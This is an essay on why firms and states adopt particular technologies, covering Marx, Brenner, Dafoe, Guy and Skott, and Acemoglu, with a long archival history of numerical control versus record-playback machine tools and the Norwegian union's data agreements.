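Marx described employers who bought machines to beat strikes, but in the first volume of *Capital* he also explained why employers might have little choice about which machines to buy. His explanation relies on what he called extra surplus value. Surplus value is the value workers add to a product beyond the value of their wages, and in his theory it is the source of profit. A firm with a better method than its rivals gains extra surplus value for as long as the rivals' method still sets the price.

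### The pressure to copy

In Marx's example, an article is worth twelve pence, with six for materials and wear on equipment and six for the hour of work needed to make it. One employer finds a way to make two articles an hour. By Marx's reckoning each is now worth ninepence, because it takes half an hour of work instead of a full hour, but other firms still use the old method and the market price is still twelve. The innovator has twice as many articles to sell, so he charges tenpence. He takes his rivals' customers and still makes a penny more on each article than he would if everyone used his method. The rivals have to copy him or lose their trade. Once they have all done so, the price falls to ninepence and the extra gain disappears, so the last firms to adopt the method stay in business but gain nothing else from it.

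Kemp-Benedict's *Cost share induced technological change and Kaldor's stylized facts* models a similar sequence. Firms adopt whatever method is profitable at current prices, and prices and wages adjust only after it spreads. Liu's *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (2025) applies Marx's version to AI and adds a later stage, in which early users' high profits attract more investment, driving profits down and concentrating production. Nobody has to intend this outcome, since even an employer who likes his workers has to copy the method as quickly as other employers do.

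In *The Economics of Global Turbulence* (1998), the historian Robert Brenner attributed the long economic slowdown that began around 1970 to overcapacity caused by rivalry between firms. German and Japanese manufacturers entered markets that American firms had dominated and sold at lower prices, while the older firms, which had already paid for their factories, stayed in business and accepted lower returns. Brenner rejected the view, held by many on both the left and the right, that strong unions had caused the slowdown by pushing up wages. He argued that profits fell in the leading economies at about the same time, although their labour movements differed greatly in strength, and that profits did not fully recover after employers defeated many of the unions in the 1980s.

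This is a serious problem for operaismo. But Brenner's two kinds of conflict, between firms and between employers and workers, are hard to separate. He noted that the German and Japanese firms combined modern equipment with relatively low wages, so American workers were partly competing with workers in a weaker position elsewhere. In earlier work on farming, he argued that competition compels people only where they depend on the market to live. English tenant farmers had to bid for their leases and so had to adopt better methods, while French peasants with a secure hold on their land could often ignore them. Competitive necessity therefore originates in relations of production, though understanding this doesn't free a firm already subject to it.

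### Competition between states

Allan Dafoe, whose work Kulveit and colleagues draw on, extends the argument from firms to whole societies. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, he agreed that technology opens a door but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A community can live as it likes for a while, but to sustain or spread its way of life, it needs resources, and it has to keep them from groups that may be richer or better armed. Most groups adapt before they lose anything, because they can see what would happen. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane.

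He thinks this also explains why scholars who study one invention closely find people arguing and making choices, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Both groups may be right about the scale they study.

Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who brought gunsmiths under central control and paid them not to make guns. Japanese lords kept stocks of matchlock guns throughout the period, so Dafoe overstates the case when he says the country lost the technology, but Japan did fall far behind. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and cannon to open the country to trade. Within fifteen years a revolution brought in a government determined to modernise.

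The case is good evidence that a society cannot refuse a powerful technology forever. But Japan's refusal lasted about two centuries, helped by the sea around it, and most people who want to restrain AI would be very happy with a much shorter delay. Dafoe also grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, likewise argue that states adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion, and that the structure of the international system affects how strongly they compete. Perry's visit also involved an enormous gap in power. When the gap is that wide, a country suffers for having no steamships at all, but who sets the pace of work in the shipyards hardly affects the outcome unless it makes a large difference to how many ships they build.

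### A cheaper method that saves no labour

Smaller cost differences can also decide competition between firms, and some of them come from the balance of power between managers and workers. For example, a firm might have two methods of making the same metal part. For each part, method A uses 20 worth of equipment and an hour of a skilled machinist's time, which costs 40. Method B uses 30 worth of equipment and also takes an hour of work, but it lets managers downgrade the job and pay only 25.

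| Method | Equipment | One hour of labour | Cost of a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, skilled rate | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| B, downgraded job | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| B, union holds the skilled rate | 30 | 40 | 70 |

B costs 5 less than A, although it saves no labour and uses more equipment. Managers cut the wage by 15 and spend 10 of the saving on the more expensive equipment. If a union can insist that whoever does the job gets 40, B costs 70 and A is cheaper. A wage of 30 would be enough to remove B's advantage.

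Method B does save skill if the machinist could earn 40 elsewhere, because it frees a scarce ability for other work. But suppose he could earn only 32 elsewhere and gets the other 8 because of his union, while the less skilled worker could earn 25 elsewhere. Method A then uses resources worth 52, and method B uses resources worth 55. Employers still prefer B, although it is more wasteful, because it lets them avoid paying the extra 8.

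Now suppose that every firm starts with A and the part sells for 60. The first firm to install B can charge 58, take customers from its rivals and make a profit of 3 on each part. As others follow, the price falls towards 55, and a firm that still spends 60 to make the part loses up to 5 on each one. Its managers may have been happy with their machinists, but they now have to respond. Competition therefore forces B to spread once one firm has adopted it, even though that first firm could have kept A.

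Competition takes time to force the switch, for the reason Brenner gave. A firm that has already paid for its A equipment, and cannot resell it, spends only 40 on each further part. At a price of 55, it does better to keep using the equipment than to scrap it and spend 55 on B. But when the equipment wears out, the 15 left after wages won't cover a replacement that costs 20.

The lower price also limits a firm's total cost, but it doesn't determine the method. A firm could keep A if its machinists accepted 35, which is 5 less than before but 10 more than the job pays under B. Its costs would then match its rivals', and it would have no competitive reason to switch to B. The machinists would have kept their skill and their place on the shop floor by taking a pay cut.

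An agreement that covers the whole sector avoids this. If every firm must pay 40 for the job, B costs all of them 70 and no firm gains by adopting it first. Customers pay 60 instead of 55, and anyone who can escape the agreement stands to gain the difference, such as a new firm that refuses to sign it or an importer from a country without one.

Carter's *A lean future for workers?* discusses a real company somewhat like B, a seat manufacturer where the sociologist Matt Vidal interviewed people for a book on lean production, the system of continuous cost-cutting that Toyota developed. One manager wanted to break up the work "so that anybody can do it". The company had also moved workers from piece rates to hourly pay, and one man who had averaged $27 an hour now got $17.55. He complained that production was "way down" because nobody would work as hard for that. His pay had fallen by 35 per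 cent, but a pay cut of that size lowers the labour cost of a seat only if output per hour falls by less than 35 per cent. The example of the metal parts is therefore too favourable to B, because it assumes that both jobs take exactly an hour.

### Machines that change how hard people work

In *Power-Biased Technological Change and the Rise in Earnings Inequality* (2005), the economists Frederick Guy and Peter Skott present a theory centred on effort. They define a worker's power as the ability to affect the employer's results through choices made on the job. Technical change is power-biased when it shifts this power between groups of workers, or between workers and firms. Their clearest example is truck driving. Before the 1980s, employers usually had only a vague idea of where their trucks were. Satellite tracking then let them see where drivers had time to spare and remove it from the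 schedule. Driving took as much skill as before, but drivers had less control over their day.

Skott and Guy (2007), in *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change*, put this into mathematics. A worker chooses a level of effort *e* to make the following as large as possible:

*p*(*e*) × [*w* − *v*(*e*) − *h*]

Here *w* is the wage, *v*(*e*) is the strain of the effort, *h* is what the worker could expect after losing the job, and *p*(*e*) reflects how long the job is likely to last. Working harder is unpleasant but makes dismissal less likely. Better monitoring strengthens the link between effort and keeping the job, so the worker works harder. With the formulas that Skott and Guy choose, and for a given *h*, better monitoring doesn't change the best wage for the employer, who therefore gets more work for the same money.

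Across a whole economy *h* changes too, and the results are less predictable. A technology that weakens workers on the job does not necessarily make them poorer. Skott and Guy simulate an economy with two groups of workers, in which the monitoring of one group improves. If firms can fairly easily substitute one group for the other, they want to hire more of the monitored workers, whose wage rises from 4.45 to 5.73. Those workers end up better off even after allowing for their extra effort. If substitution is very difficult, their wage falls to 2.55 while the other group's rises to 8.11.

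Guy and Skott also use a version of the model to ask whether firms might profit from an inferior technique. In their example, firms adopt one that is 25 per cent less efficient but makes monitoring easier. Effort rises by about a third, wages fall from 4.91 to 4.12, and profits rise from 1.40 to 1.54. This looks like a stronger case than B, since profits rise even though firms give up a quarter of their technical efficiency.

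But the example compares two economies in which every firm uses the same technique, and some of the extra profit comes from the general fall in wages. A firm that switched alone would still face the old wage level. Guy and Skott don't report what it would earn, but their equations give a profit of about 1.11, less than before it switched. Employers would gain if they all switched together, but none would want to go first, so competition would tend to keep this technique out. A weaker form of their conclusion still holds, because by the same equations a technique that sacrificed less than about 20 per cent of efficiency would also raise the first firm's profit, and could then spread as B does.

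Guy and Skott consider what would happen if unions set the level of effort. Firms would then have no reason to adopt a technique that pays only by making people work harder, but they would still adopt one that produces more from the same effort. In the same way, the union rate of 40 stops firms from adopting B but not a method that really needs less labour. This counts against the usual view that strong unions merely obstruct progress. Guy and Skott admit that the case is extreme, and their formal model covers only individual workers, not collective action.

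### When scarce labour encourages machines

The same union rate that protects machinists from a method using cheaper workers can expose them to one that needs no workers. Suppose method C consists entirely of equipment and costs 62. At a wage of 40, A is still the cheapest method at 60. If the union then wins a rise to 45, A costs 65 and the employer has a reason to install C.

*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, gives a general condition for how a shortage of workers affects whether firms adopt or develop better technology. A shortage encourages them to do so if the technology lowers the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more worker, and discourages them if the technology raises it. Acemoglu calls the first kind of technology strongly labour saving and the second strongly labour complementary. If output is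 a function *F*(*L*, *θ*) of labour and technology, the cross-derivative ∂²*F*/∂*L*∂*θ* is negative in the first case and positive in the second.

In a hypothetical small workshop, each worker makes 10 parts a day by hand. The owner can buy a robot that makes 60 parts a day by itself but takes over some of the work, so that each worker adds only 6. Or he can buy better hand tools that let each worker make 12.5. With ten workers, the robot raises daily output from 100 to 120 and the tools raise it to 125. With eight workers, output starts at 80, the robot raises it to 108 and the tools raise it to 100. If either purchase costs the equivalent of 24 parts a day, the owner with ten workers buys the tools and the owner with eight buys the robot.

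Acemoglu showed that many standard models of economic growth assume technology that raises the value of an additional worker's output, so scarce labour discourages innovation in them. In models where machines take over workers' tasks, scarce labour can encourage innovation instead. A wage that a union or a law holds above the market level has much the same effect as scarcity, as long as firms respond by hiring fewer people. The size of these effects in practice has to be measured.

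The theory casts doubt on the idea that workers can steer AI by making themselves more expensive. An AI system that decides insurance claims alone resembles the robot, and one that helps a clerk decide them resembles the tools. Where both are available, higher wages could push the employer towards the system that replaces the clerk. Workers who want the system that helps them may do better to bargain over what the firm installs and who makes the final decision, rather than over pay alone.

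Automation also partly limits itself. Liu points out that displaced workers become cheap to hire, which weakens the case for costly robots. In the example, A stays ahead of C as long as machinists earn less than 42. But this keeps people employed by keeping them poor, and it stops working if the price of C keeps falling.

### What gives firms room, and what takes it away

Real firms often survive for years without using the cheapest method, partly because some have market power. A firm that can sell its parts at 70 because it has few rivals can keep using A, even at a cost of 60, as long as its owners accept a smaller profit than B would bring. This gives managers more choice, but workers have a say in it only if they have some leverage of their own. Managers may instead use their freedom to buy control over workers, as McCormick's did.

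Subsidies work in a similar way. If a government paid 10 towards the equipment for B, that method would cost 60 even at the union rate, the same as A. A public customer can therefore undo what a union has achieved in the market, and the US Air Force's support for numerical control shows that this is a real possibility.

Selection can also be slow or incomplete. Old equipment may last for decades, and competition can only select among methods that somebody has already developed. In Kemp-Benedict's model, firms search for improvements at random and close to what they already do. If engineers spend twenty years improving B and nobody works on A, B's eventual success is poor evidence of what A could have become. Dafoe, however, thinks people often exaggerate the importance of early choices, and that most technologies that won would have won anyway because of their costs and benefits. One can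 settle this only case by case.

Some managers don't look very hard for better methods. Vidal found that many of the American manufacturers he studied were slow to adopt lean production fully, and he concluded that their managers "settle for good enough". Decker's post *Why do firms choose to be inefficient?* cites a 1983 model by the economist Oliver Hart in which managers do only as much as competition requires. Decker thinks this applies to owners too, because extra money matters less to people who are already comfortable, and that owners take risks with new methods when they are in danger of going bankrupt.

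Carter replies to Vidal with Marx's argument that any advantage the first adopters of lean production enjoy will not last, because other firms will have to respond. He says Vidal has mistaken a moment in this process for a stable state. One could test this by returning to the 31 firms in Vidal's study to see whether those that settled for good enough survived, but Vidal did his research before the crash of 2008 and doesn't name the companies, so outsiders cannot check. Vidal also concedes that he has no systematic data showing that firms which give workers more say perform better. Carter may well be right that competition pushes firms to respond, but he has no figures for how quickly it does so, and a firm that can settle for good enough for fifteen years has had a real choice during that time.

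Mobile capital shortens that period. If owners can build a factory abroad and pay 25 for the downgraded job there, an agreement that binds every domestic firm no longer covers all their competitors. Even a credible threat to move can persuade a union to accept B at home. Investors add to the pressure when they can easily sell their shares in a firm that accepts modest profits. An agreement therefore has to cover every firm competing in the market. Where it cannot, a government can try to apply the same conditions to imports, at the risk of retaliation and higher prices.

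Rival states are harder to deal with than rival firms. A government can make a rule for all its own firms, but it may hesitate if it thinks a hostile country will gain from the cheaper method. Dafoe observes that the fear of losing ground to an adversary is still a powerful argument in domestic politics, even in peaceful countries. How much this fear should count depends on the size of the advantage. A rich state could bear a difference of 5 in 60 for a very long time, but probably not one that quickly made its army useless. States could agree to a treaty, as firms can agree to sector-wide terms, but no authority stands above states to enforce it, and each would need a way to check that the others were complying.

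## Numerical control against record-playback: what the archives show

After the Second World War, American engineers developed two ways of running a machine tool from a tape. In record-playback, a machinist made one part by hand while a recorder stored the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them. In numerical control, or N/C, a programmer worked out the movements in an office and coded them as numbers, so nobody had to make a first part by hand. N/C spread throughout the industrial world, while record-playback almost vanished from machine tools.

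In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) argued that N/C won largely because the US Air Force paid for it and because managers wanted to take control of production away from machinists. Noble's *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984) gives the full history, drawing on company and university papers, patents and interviews with many of the engineers. It provides a case that Panzieri and Tronti lacked. Engineers built both N/C and record-playback machines, so one can ask why buyers preferred N/C.

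### From the machinist's hands to the tape

A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating tool. The machinist reads the blueprint, clamps a block of metal to the table and turns handwheels that move the table and the tool. He chooses how deep to cut, how fast the tool turns and how fast the metal moves past it. Castings vary and tools wear down, so he watches and listens to the cut, stops to measure, and adjusts these settings as he goes.

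Manufacturers could already automate the production of parts they made in large numbers. They used special machines, or fitted ordinary ones with jigs and fixtures, which guide the tool and hold the metal in place, so that less skilled workers could run them. This equipment cost too much for short runs, which made up most metalworking. For curved surfaces, some shops used tracers. A tracer works like a key-copying machine, with a stylus that follows a template while the cutter repeats its path in the metal. Each new contour needs its own template.

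Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, built a record-playback system in 1946 and 1947. Someone cut the first part by hand, or moved a stylus over a template, while small generators turned the movement along each axis into an electrical signal and magnetic tape stored the signals. When the engineers played the tape back, the signals drove motors that repeated the movements to within about a thousandth of an inch. Leif Eric de Neergaard, who coined the name "record-playback" in a 1945 patent application, developed his own version at the Gisholt Machine Tool Company in Wisconsin from 1950.

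John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, had the idea that became N/C. He sold it to the Air Force in 1949 and hired the Servomechanisms Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had experience with gunfire control, to do most of the research. The laboratory demonstrated an N/C milling machine in 1952. To make a tape for it, a programmer described the part mathematically, calculated the path of the tool's centre, and broke the curves into short straight lines. He then turned each line into a numerical code and punched it into paper tape. The control unit converted the code into electrical pulses for the motors. Even a fairly simple part could require many hours of calculation.

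Noble compares the two methods to two ways of making a roll for a player piano. The maker can record a pianist at the keyboard or mark out the notes on paper from the printed score. A recording captures things the pianist does without thinking, whereas someone who works from the score has to specify everything in advance.

GE did not design record-playback to protect machinists. Harry Palmer, Holmes's superior, called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", since a firm could use one expert to make the tapes and cheaper workers to run the machines. But a shop that made small batches would have needed a machinist for each new part. Because machinists made the tapes by doing their ordinary job, their union could easily have argued that tape-making belonged to its members. In 1968 a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress found six record-playback jig borers (machines that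 make precisely placed holes) in British factories. The machinists who ran them still controlled the work and earned the same rates as on conventional machines. Six machines are a very small sample, but they suggest that the method could leave machinists in charge.

### How the Air Force made a market

Noble divides the influences on a machine's design into horizontal relations, between firms, and vertical relations, between managers and workers. The Air Force had the most influence over the horizontal relations in the early years of numerical control.

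Three years after the MIT demonstration, no aerospace company had been willing to risk its own money on an N/C system, according to Jack Rosenberg, who designed one himself. The Air Force was then planning to spend about $60 million on machine tools to stockpile for a future war. In 1955 William Webster and other enthusiasts in its procurement branch had the specifications for many of these machines changed from tracer control to N/C. The Air Force ordered 63 new N/C machines and paid to convert 42 tracer machines that contractors were already using. It put the machines in aircraft factories instead of storage, and paid the contractors to learn how to operate and maintain them.

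Machine-tool builders, who had mostly ignored N/C, now rushed to develop it. They competed to meet the Air Force's requirements and had little reason to make anything a small workshop could afford. In his 1979 chapter, Noble puts military spending on N/C between 1949 and 1959 at no less than $62 million. In the book he credits the figure to an estimate by Rosenberg and applies it to the 1955 purchases, so it indicates the rough scale of the spending better than the exact total.

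The Air Force also influenced how people wrote the tapes. At MIT, the mathematician Douglas Ross led the development of APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), a language in which a programmer described a part in English-like statements and a computer calculated the tool's path. APT was flexible enough for almost any shape and any make of machine, but it needed the largest computers then available and, in its early years, professional mathematicians to use it. Ross later admitted that it was "erratic and unreliable" for a long time. Many aircraft companies had simpler languages that already worked, but the Air Force wanted a common one so that it could move production quickly from one factory to another in wartime. The industry adopted APT as its standard, and managers made their programmers switch.

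Firms that wanted military work then had to adopt APT too. A. S. Thomas, whose company sold a simpler language called NUFORM, told a Senate committee in 1971 that government contracts specified APT and so shut out small shops. He had a commercial interest, but a 1974 study for the US Army found that programmers needed a third to a half as long with NUFORM as with APT. The wider figures also fit his complaint. By 1973, a generation after the project began, less than 1 per cent of American machine tools had numerical control. Shops with fewer than a hundred employees made up 83 per cent of the metalworking industry but owned 22 per cent of the N/C machines.

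The Air Force had good technical reasons for some of this. *VAULT // 1958* (1958), a feature from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reprints an article of the time explaining that builders of missiles and supersonic aircraft needed parts that were both very strong and very light. They wanted to cut large sections from single pieces of metal instead of riveting or welding smaller ones together. These shapes were hard to cut by any earlier method, and a customer who needed them would pay a high price. Everyone else was worse off, because the industry learned to build the equipment that this customer wanted.

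### An Air Force engineer who preferred record-playback

The strongest written evidence for record-playback comes from inside the Air Force. Thomas Edwards, an engineer with long experience of metalworking, monitored the MIT project for the Air Force in 1951. That summer Lockheed, working under an Air Force contract, asked for bids to build a machine that could cut wing panels. Giddings and Lewis, a machine-tool builder, proposed to control the machine with GE's record-playback system. Edwards recommended the bid, and it won.

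Edwards wrote that recording a movement was "most likely to be a much cheaper method" than calculating it. A shop could make the recording while it cut the first part, and it would not need a high-speed computer. To answer one of the main practical complaints, that recording tied up an expensive machine, he proposed a small office version of a milling machine on which an operator could make the tape. William Pease, who directed the MIT project, told a colleague that Edwards doubted the value of MIT's system because its tapes were so difficult to prepare. Pease thought this unjustified, since "the problems of tape preparation have never been adequately studied." By 1955 the laboratory had studied them, and its assistant director reported to the Air Force that programming some jobs by hand cost enough to cancel the savings from N/C.

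Edwards lost the argument long before that. He was a middle-ranking civilian, while MIT was also working on the Air Force's air-defence system and needed uses for its large digital computer. Giddings and Lewis kept GE's playback equipment for the Lockheed machine but decided to produce the magnetic tapes by computer, and successfully demonstrated the result in 1955. Much of the record-playback equipment therefore went into use on the factory floor, but no machinist made the recordings. GE at first explained in the manuals for its later tape controls that users could make tapes either at the machine or by computer. It soon removed the passage, although the controls could still record.

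These letters and memoranda date from the time of the decision, so they are better evidence than the engineers' later recollections. They show that a well-informed official thought record-playback would work and would cost less. They also suggest that he failed because MIT's researchers wanted to extend digital computing and the Air Force had already invested heavily in them. Nobody mentions unions or shop-floor discipline in the passages Noble quotes. Besides Noble's, there is a book-length account of the laboratory's work by J. Francis Reintjes, who worked on the project at MIT (Reintjes (1991), in *Numerical control*).

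### Did managers choose N/C to control machinists?

Noble's evidence about vertical relations begins with a strike in January 1946, when the United Electrical Workers stopped work at GE's plants across the country. In Schenectady, local businessmen, clergymen and a former mayor supported the strikers, and in March GE agreed to raise pay by 18.5 cents an hour. Machinists and toolmakers led the union. Lemuel Boulware, the vice-president who later took charge of GE's labour relations, reportedly told managers that employees had come to believe "they were in the driver's seat", and that this had to be reversed. Later in 1946, Holmes read the *Fortune* article "Machines Without Men" and began his project.

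GE did not tell the union about the recordings, and had its engineers rather than its machinists cut all the metal for them. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut, then a GE publicist, recalled that the company "wanted no publicity this time". Parsons also kept his plans from the United Auto Workers, which represented his employees.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the project GE began after the strike and hid from the union was record-playback. The strike may help explain why GE wanted to automate machine tools, but cannot by itself explain why the company later preferred N/C. Noble presents the strike as background to the project but quotes nobody at GE giving it as the reason. The secrecy was also limited, since GE demonstrated the system to machine-tool builders, the trade press and the Air Force.

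In the interviews, Orrin Livingston, a consulting engineer on both of GE's projects, said managers preferred N/C because they could sit in their offices, write down what they wanted and tell someone to "do it". Earl Troup, who dealt with industrial customers, said that record-playback left the machinist in control of the speed, the number of cuts and the output, while N/C moved that control to management. "And why shouldn't we have control over it?" he asked. Three people from GE remembered a visiting engineer who wanted a machine that would "do what I say, not what I do". Noble thinks the visitor meant that a recording could be no better than the machinist who made it, and that the person giving the orders should be a manager.

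These men were speaking about thirty years later, and their memories were not always accurate. Palmer recalled that GE stopped promoting record-playback after 1949 because it had accepted an N/C order worth several million dollars. But MIT had no working machine to show until 1952, the large orders came in 1955, and GE was still offering record-playback to Giddings and Lewis in 1951. Noble also words the remarks by Livingston and Troup slightly differently in the chapter and the book, so at least one version is not exact, though the sense is the same in both. He says he wrote the book as a contribution to the labour movement, which might have made him especially interested in remarks like these. But the engineers had no obvious reason to invent a motive that reflected poorly on their employer, and Troup was defending it.

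Some written evidence from the period supports them. An N/C designer complained that when machinists programmed a machine themselves, the method "does not contribute toward close production control by management". At the public demonstration of APT in 1959, an Air Force general said it would do away with the need for many machinists and technicians, though he expected it to create other work for them. MIT Science Reporter's television film *Automatically Programmed Tools* (1959) instead said that N/C would free a limited pool of skilled workers for other purposes. An employer short of machinists and one who wants to depend on them less may well buy the same machine, so the purchase alone doesn't show which motive mattered more. The Air Force's records might have helped, but they had been destroyed before Noble began his research.

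Holmes, who had the most reason to regret record-playback's failure, mainly blamed other things. "No one wanted it," he said. The system contained about two hundred electronic tubes, and factory managers thought it was too complicated. It had trouble stopping and restarting without losing its place. It copied any errors in the template and added some of its own, at a time when aircraft companies were demanding extreme accuracy. Some visitors asked why they should record a template when they could just reuse it. GE sold only to machine-tool builders and never advertised the system to the workshops that might have used it. The engineers had plans to correct some of these faults but ran out of money.

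### An experiment at Ford

The best evidence that managers would pay for control comes from Ford, although the tapes there weren't made by record-playback. In the late 1960s Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor in Ford's tool and die shop at Dearborn, Michigan, thought the company's computer language for N/C was too expensive for simple cuts. He spent a few hours teaching two machinists to write N/C tapes with a calculator, a tape punch and five or six basic commands. They programmed three typical parts, and so did Ford's programming office. The machinists' tapes cost a fifth as much and took a quarter of the time.

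Ford let the shop use Kuhn's method for all its straight cuts for about a year and a half. As contract negotiations approached, the United Auto Workers complained that Ford was using N/C to take work away from union members, and insisted that machinists keep the programming. Ford refused, and Kuhn's superiors ordered him to return to the computer language. In 1972 he tried again, with a method much closer to record-playback. An operator traced a plaster or plastic model of a part with a probe, and the equipment produced the N/C tape. Making the tape for a window mechanism took ten minutes instead of the days needed with the usual method, but Ford did not adopt the new method.

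The first experiment is close to the test that the McCormick case suggested, because Ford had used the cheaper method in normal production and then gave it up. Noble says Ford's managers had acknowledged the savings. But his account depends heavily on Kuhn, who had invented the method and was still angry about its rejection, and the trial covered only three parts. The events also count against the hope that workers can steer technology by bargaining over it, since the machinists were already writing the tapes and lost the work when their union asked for a right to it. Ford may have been willing to let them control the work as long as it could take that control back.

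Workers had even less influence on the earlier choice between record-playback and N/C. Nobody represented machinists when the Air Force wrote its specifications. Union leaders did have some warning, though. In 1949 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), refused to advise GE on automatic controls. He then wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, predicting factories without employees and offering his help. He suggested that the union might develop the technology before the companies did, or might decide to suppress it. Other unionists he approached were too busy with immediate disputes to pay much attention.

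### Aircraft parts and small workshops

Noble concedes in his 1979 chapter that the Air Force wanted machines that could cut along four or five axes, and that neither record-playback nor a machinist working by hand could do this. Three axes move the tool left and right, forwards and back, and up and down, and further axes tilt the tool or the metal. Record-playback needs a machinist to make the cut first, and a machinist cannot coordinate five movements at once.

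The Air Force's order only partly supports this objection, because just five of the 105 machines had five axes. The other hundred had three, which GE's engineers believed record-playback could manage, although they had demonstrated it only on a two-axis lathe. So the need for five-axis machines explains why the Air Force had to develop N/C, but not why it bought so much of it. One other reason was that a single system for every machine was easier to supply in wartime. Another was that N/C promised larger savings on templates, jigs and skilled labour than record-playback did, as Noble grants.

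A second objection comes from small firms. In The New York Review of Books in December 1984, B. Kuttner, president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, replied to a review of Noble's book by the journalist James Fallows. Kuttner said about 90 per cent of N/C machines were in job shops, which make parts to order and mostly employ fewer than fifty people. He said these shops were "Ma and Pa" businesses, not the large corporations in Noble's story, and had bought the machines because N/C suited batches of roughly 50 to 2,000 parts. He added that he had never seen N/C succeed without an experienced machinist in control of it.

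Fallows had admired Noble's history but thought Noble exaggerated the harm automation does to skilled work. He agreed with Kuttner that N/C could make a workshop more flexible, but disagreed with Kuttner's numbers. A 1983 survey by the magazine *American Machinist* found that plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 per cent of the N/C equipment, so Kuttner's 90 per cent cannot be right if he meant independent shops with fewer than fifty people.

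The survey still supports part of his case. The same large plants had 60 per cent of all machine tools, so by 1983 N/C was no more concentrated in them than other equipment was. Smaller plants had about 40 per cent of the N/C tools, nearly double the share that Noble reports for 1973. Small firms evidently wanted N/C once it became cheaper, and most of them had no Air Force contract to pay for it. But Kuttner is explaining why people bought N/C in the 1980s, when computers were far cheaper and hardly anyone was selling record-playback for machine tools. He says very little in his letter about why the industry had developed N/C and neglected record-playback thirty years earlier.

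### What might have won without the subsidy

Record-playback did succeed in one industry. George Devol used it for the first industrial robot, the Unimate, which General Motors bought in 1961. An operator guided the robot's arm through a job such as spot welding, and the robot repeated the movements. Joseph Engelberger, who ran the company that made the robot, had looked into numerical control and found it too difficult and expensive, because an arm moving freely through space is hard to describe mathematically. Some managers objected that workers would program the robots to go slowly, but their firms bought the robots anyway. The method was therefore practical, and employers would accept tapes made by workers when the alternative cost much more.

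For machine tools, the evidence points the other way. GE demonstrated record-playback in 1947, two years before Parsons had his Air Force contract. Machine-tool builders turned it down before it had a subsidised rival, although GE's poor marketing and an unfinished design may have been to blame. N/C also sold without direct military support. The Air Force mainly bought machines that could follow a continuous curve. It had no programme for simpler N/C machines, which moved the tool from point to point for drilling and straight cuts, but Rosenberg estimates that these outsold the complicated ones by about ten to one in the 1960s. Japanese and West German firms, which did not build for the American military, also concentrated on N/C, in cheaper forms that were easier to program.

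Noble therefore has good evidence that a workable alternative existed and that some managers disliked it because it relied on machinists. He has not shown that it would have beaten N/C in an open market. That would have been hard to show, because firms rarely checked afterwards whether a machine had paid for itself. In 1975 the US government's auditors found no reliable way to predict all the costs of an N/C installation. Without such figures, nobody can say which method would have been cheaper, or whether cost explains why N/C won.

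The subsidy probably delayed simple numerical control (N/C) and favoured versions that took programming away from the shop floor. Rough Type's *The politics of programming*, an extract from a book by the technology writer Nicholas Carr, describes one of the versions the subsidy put at a disadvantage, Felix Caruthers's Specialmatic, which let a machinist set the whole program with keys and dials at the machine. Carr writes that it never gained a foothold, which is a little too strong. Gisholt and another machine-tool company adopted it for a time, and Caruthers later managed engineering at Bendix, a leading N/C manufacturer. Bendix had built its first systems for aircraft companies and struggled to sell them to anyone else. In the mid-1960s, under Caruthers, it produced a cheaper control that let the operator override every function, and this sold well.

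The case is also weaker evidence about competition than Noble's argument might suggest. Aircraft companies often worked on cost-plus contracts, under which the government repaid their costs and added a profit, so they could install an expensive method without fear of a cheaper rival. Their choices therefore can't show how long a firm without such contracts could have kept a method that cost more but gave its managers greater control. The case does show that a state can impose a technology on an industry that had declined to buy it. The government did so for military reasons, and the machinists who would have to work with the technology had no say.

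## The same machines in different workplaces

Air Force money helped N/C spread, but it did not determine who would control the machines once factories had them. By the late 1970s manufacturers were selling machines with computer numerical control (CNC), in which a small computer at the machine stores the program. A machinist can then correct a mistake on the spot, if the employer allows it, instead of waiting for the programming office to punch a new tape.

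Noble compared two factories whose managers had decided differently: GE's aircraft engine plant at Lynn, Massachusetts, and the state-owned weapons factory at Kongsberg, Norway, which he studied on a visit to Scandinavia in 1978. They had roughly the same number of employees, made similar products, including aircraft parts and turbines, and had a similar mix of military and commercial customers. They also used the same types of CNC machine, though Kongsberg's were mainly European and Lynn's mainly Japanese.

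At Lynn only supervisors and programmers could edit a program, and managers often locked the controls. If a program failed during the second or third shift, when the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg the operators routinely did all the editing. They changed the order of the cuts, added or removed operations, and sometimes altered the whole structure of a program, for safety and convenience as well as efficiency. After finishing a batch, an operator pressed a button to produce a corrected tape, and a programmer approved it for the factory's library. One programmer told Noble that he didn't mind operators changing his work because "the operator knows best". Most of the programmers had been machine operators themselves, and they dealt with customers and wrote most of the programs for complicated aircraft parts.

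### What the Norwegian union did

Norway's Iron and Metalworkers' Union began preparing for computers in 1971. It hired the Norwegian Computing Center, a government-run research institute, to study the new systems for planning and controlling production. Employers had no part in the project. Shop stewards helped write textbooks on the technology for other shop stewards. The union also created the post of data shop steward and later negotiated data agreements, which set out its right to take part in decisions about technology. It signed one with the national employers' federation, and its local branches signed others with individual companies.

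Kongsberg was the first factory to try this. Its data shop steward, a former assembly worker, examined each new computer system early enough for the union to object. He looked especially for features that could measure one person's output or monitor the shop floor, and according to Noble he always found some. The union worried that a steward who spent his time on computers might start to think like the engineers and managers, so it assigned another man to watch him.

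Noble considers this project the most important reason for the operators' position, but he mentions several others. Norwegian law gave unions a right to information and encouraged workers to take part in decisions about their conditions. The union branch was powerful, the town was close-knit, and the factory was important to the state's industrial policy. He admits that the arrangement was unusual even in Norway.

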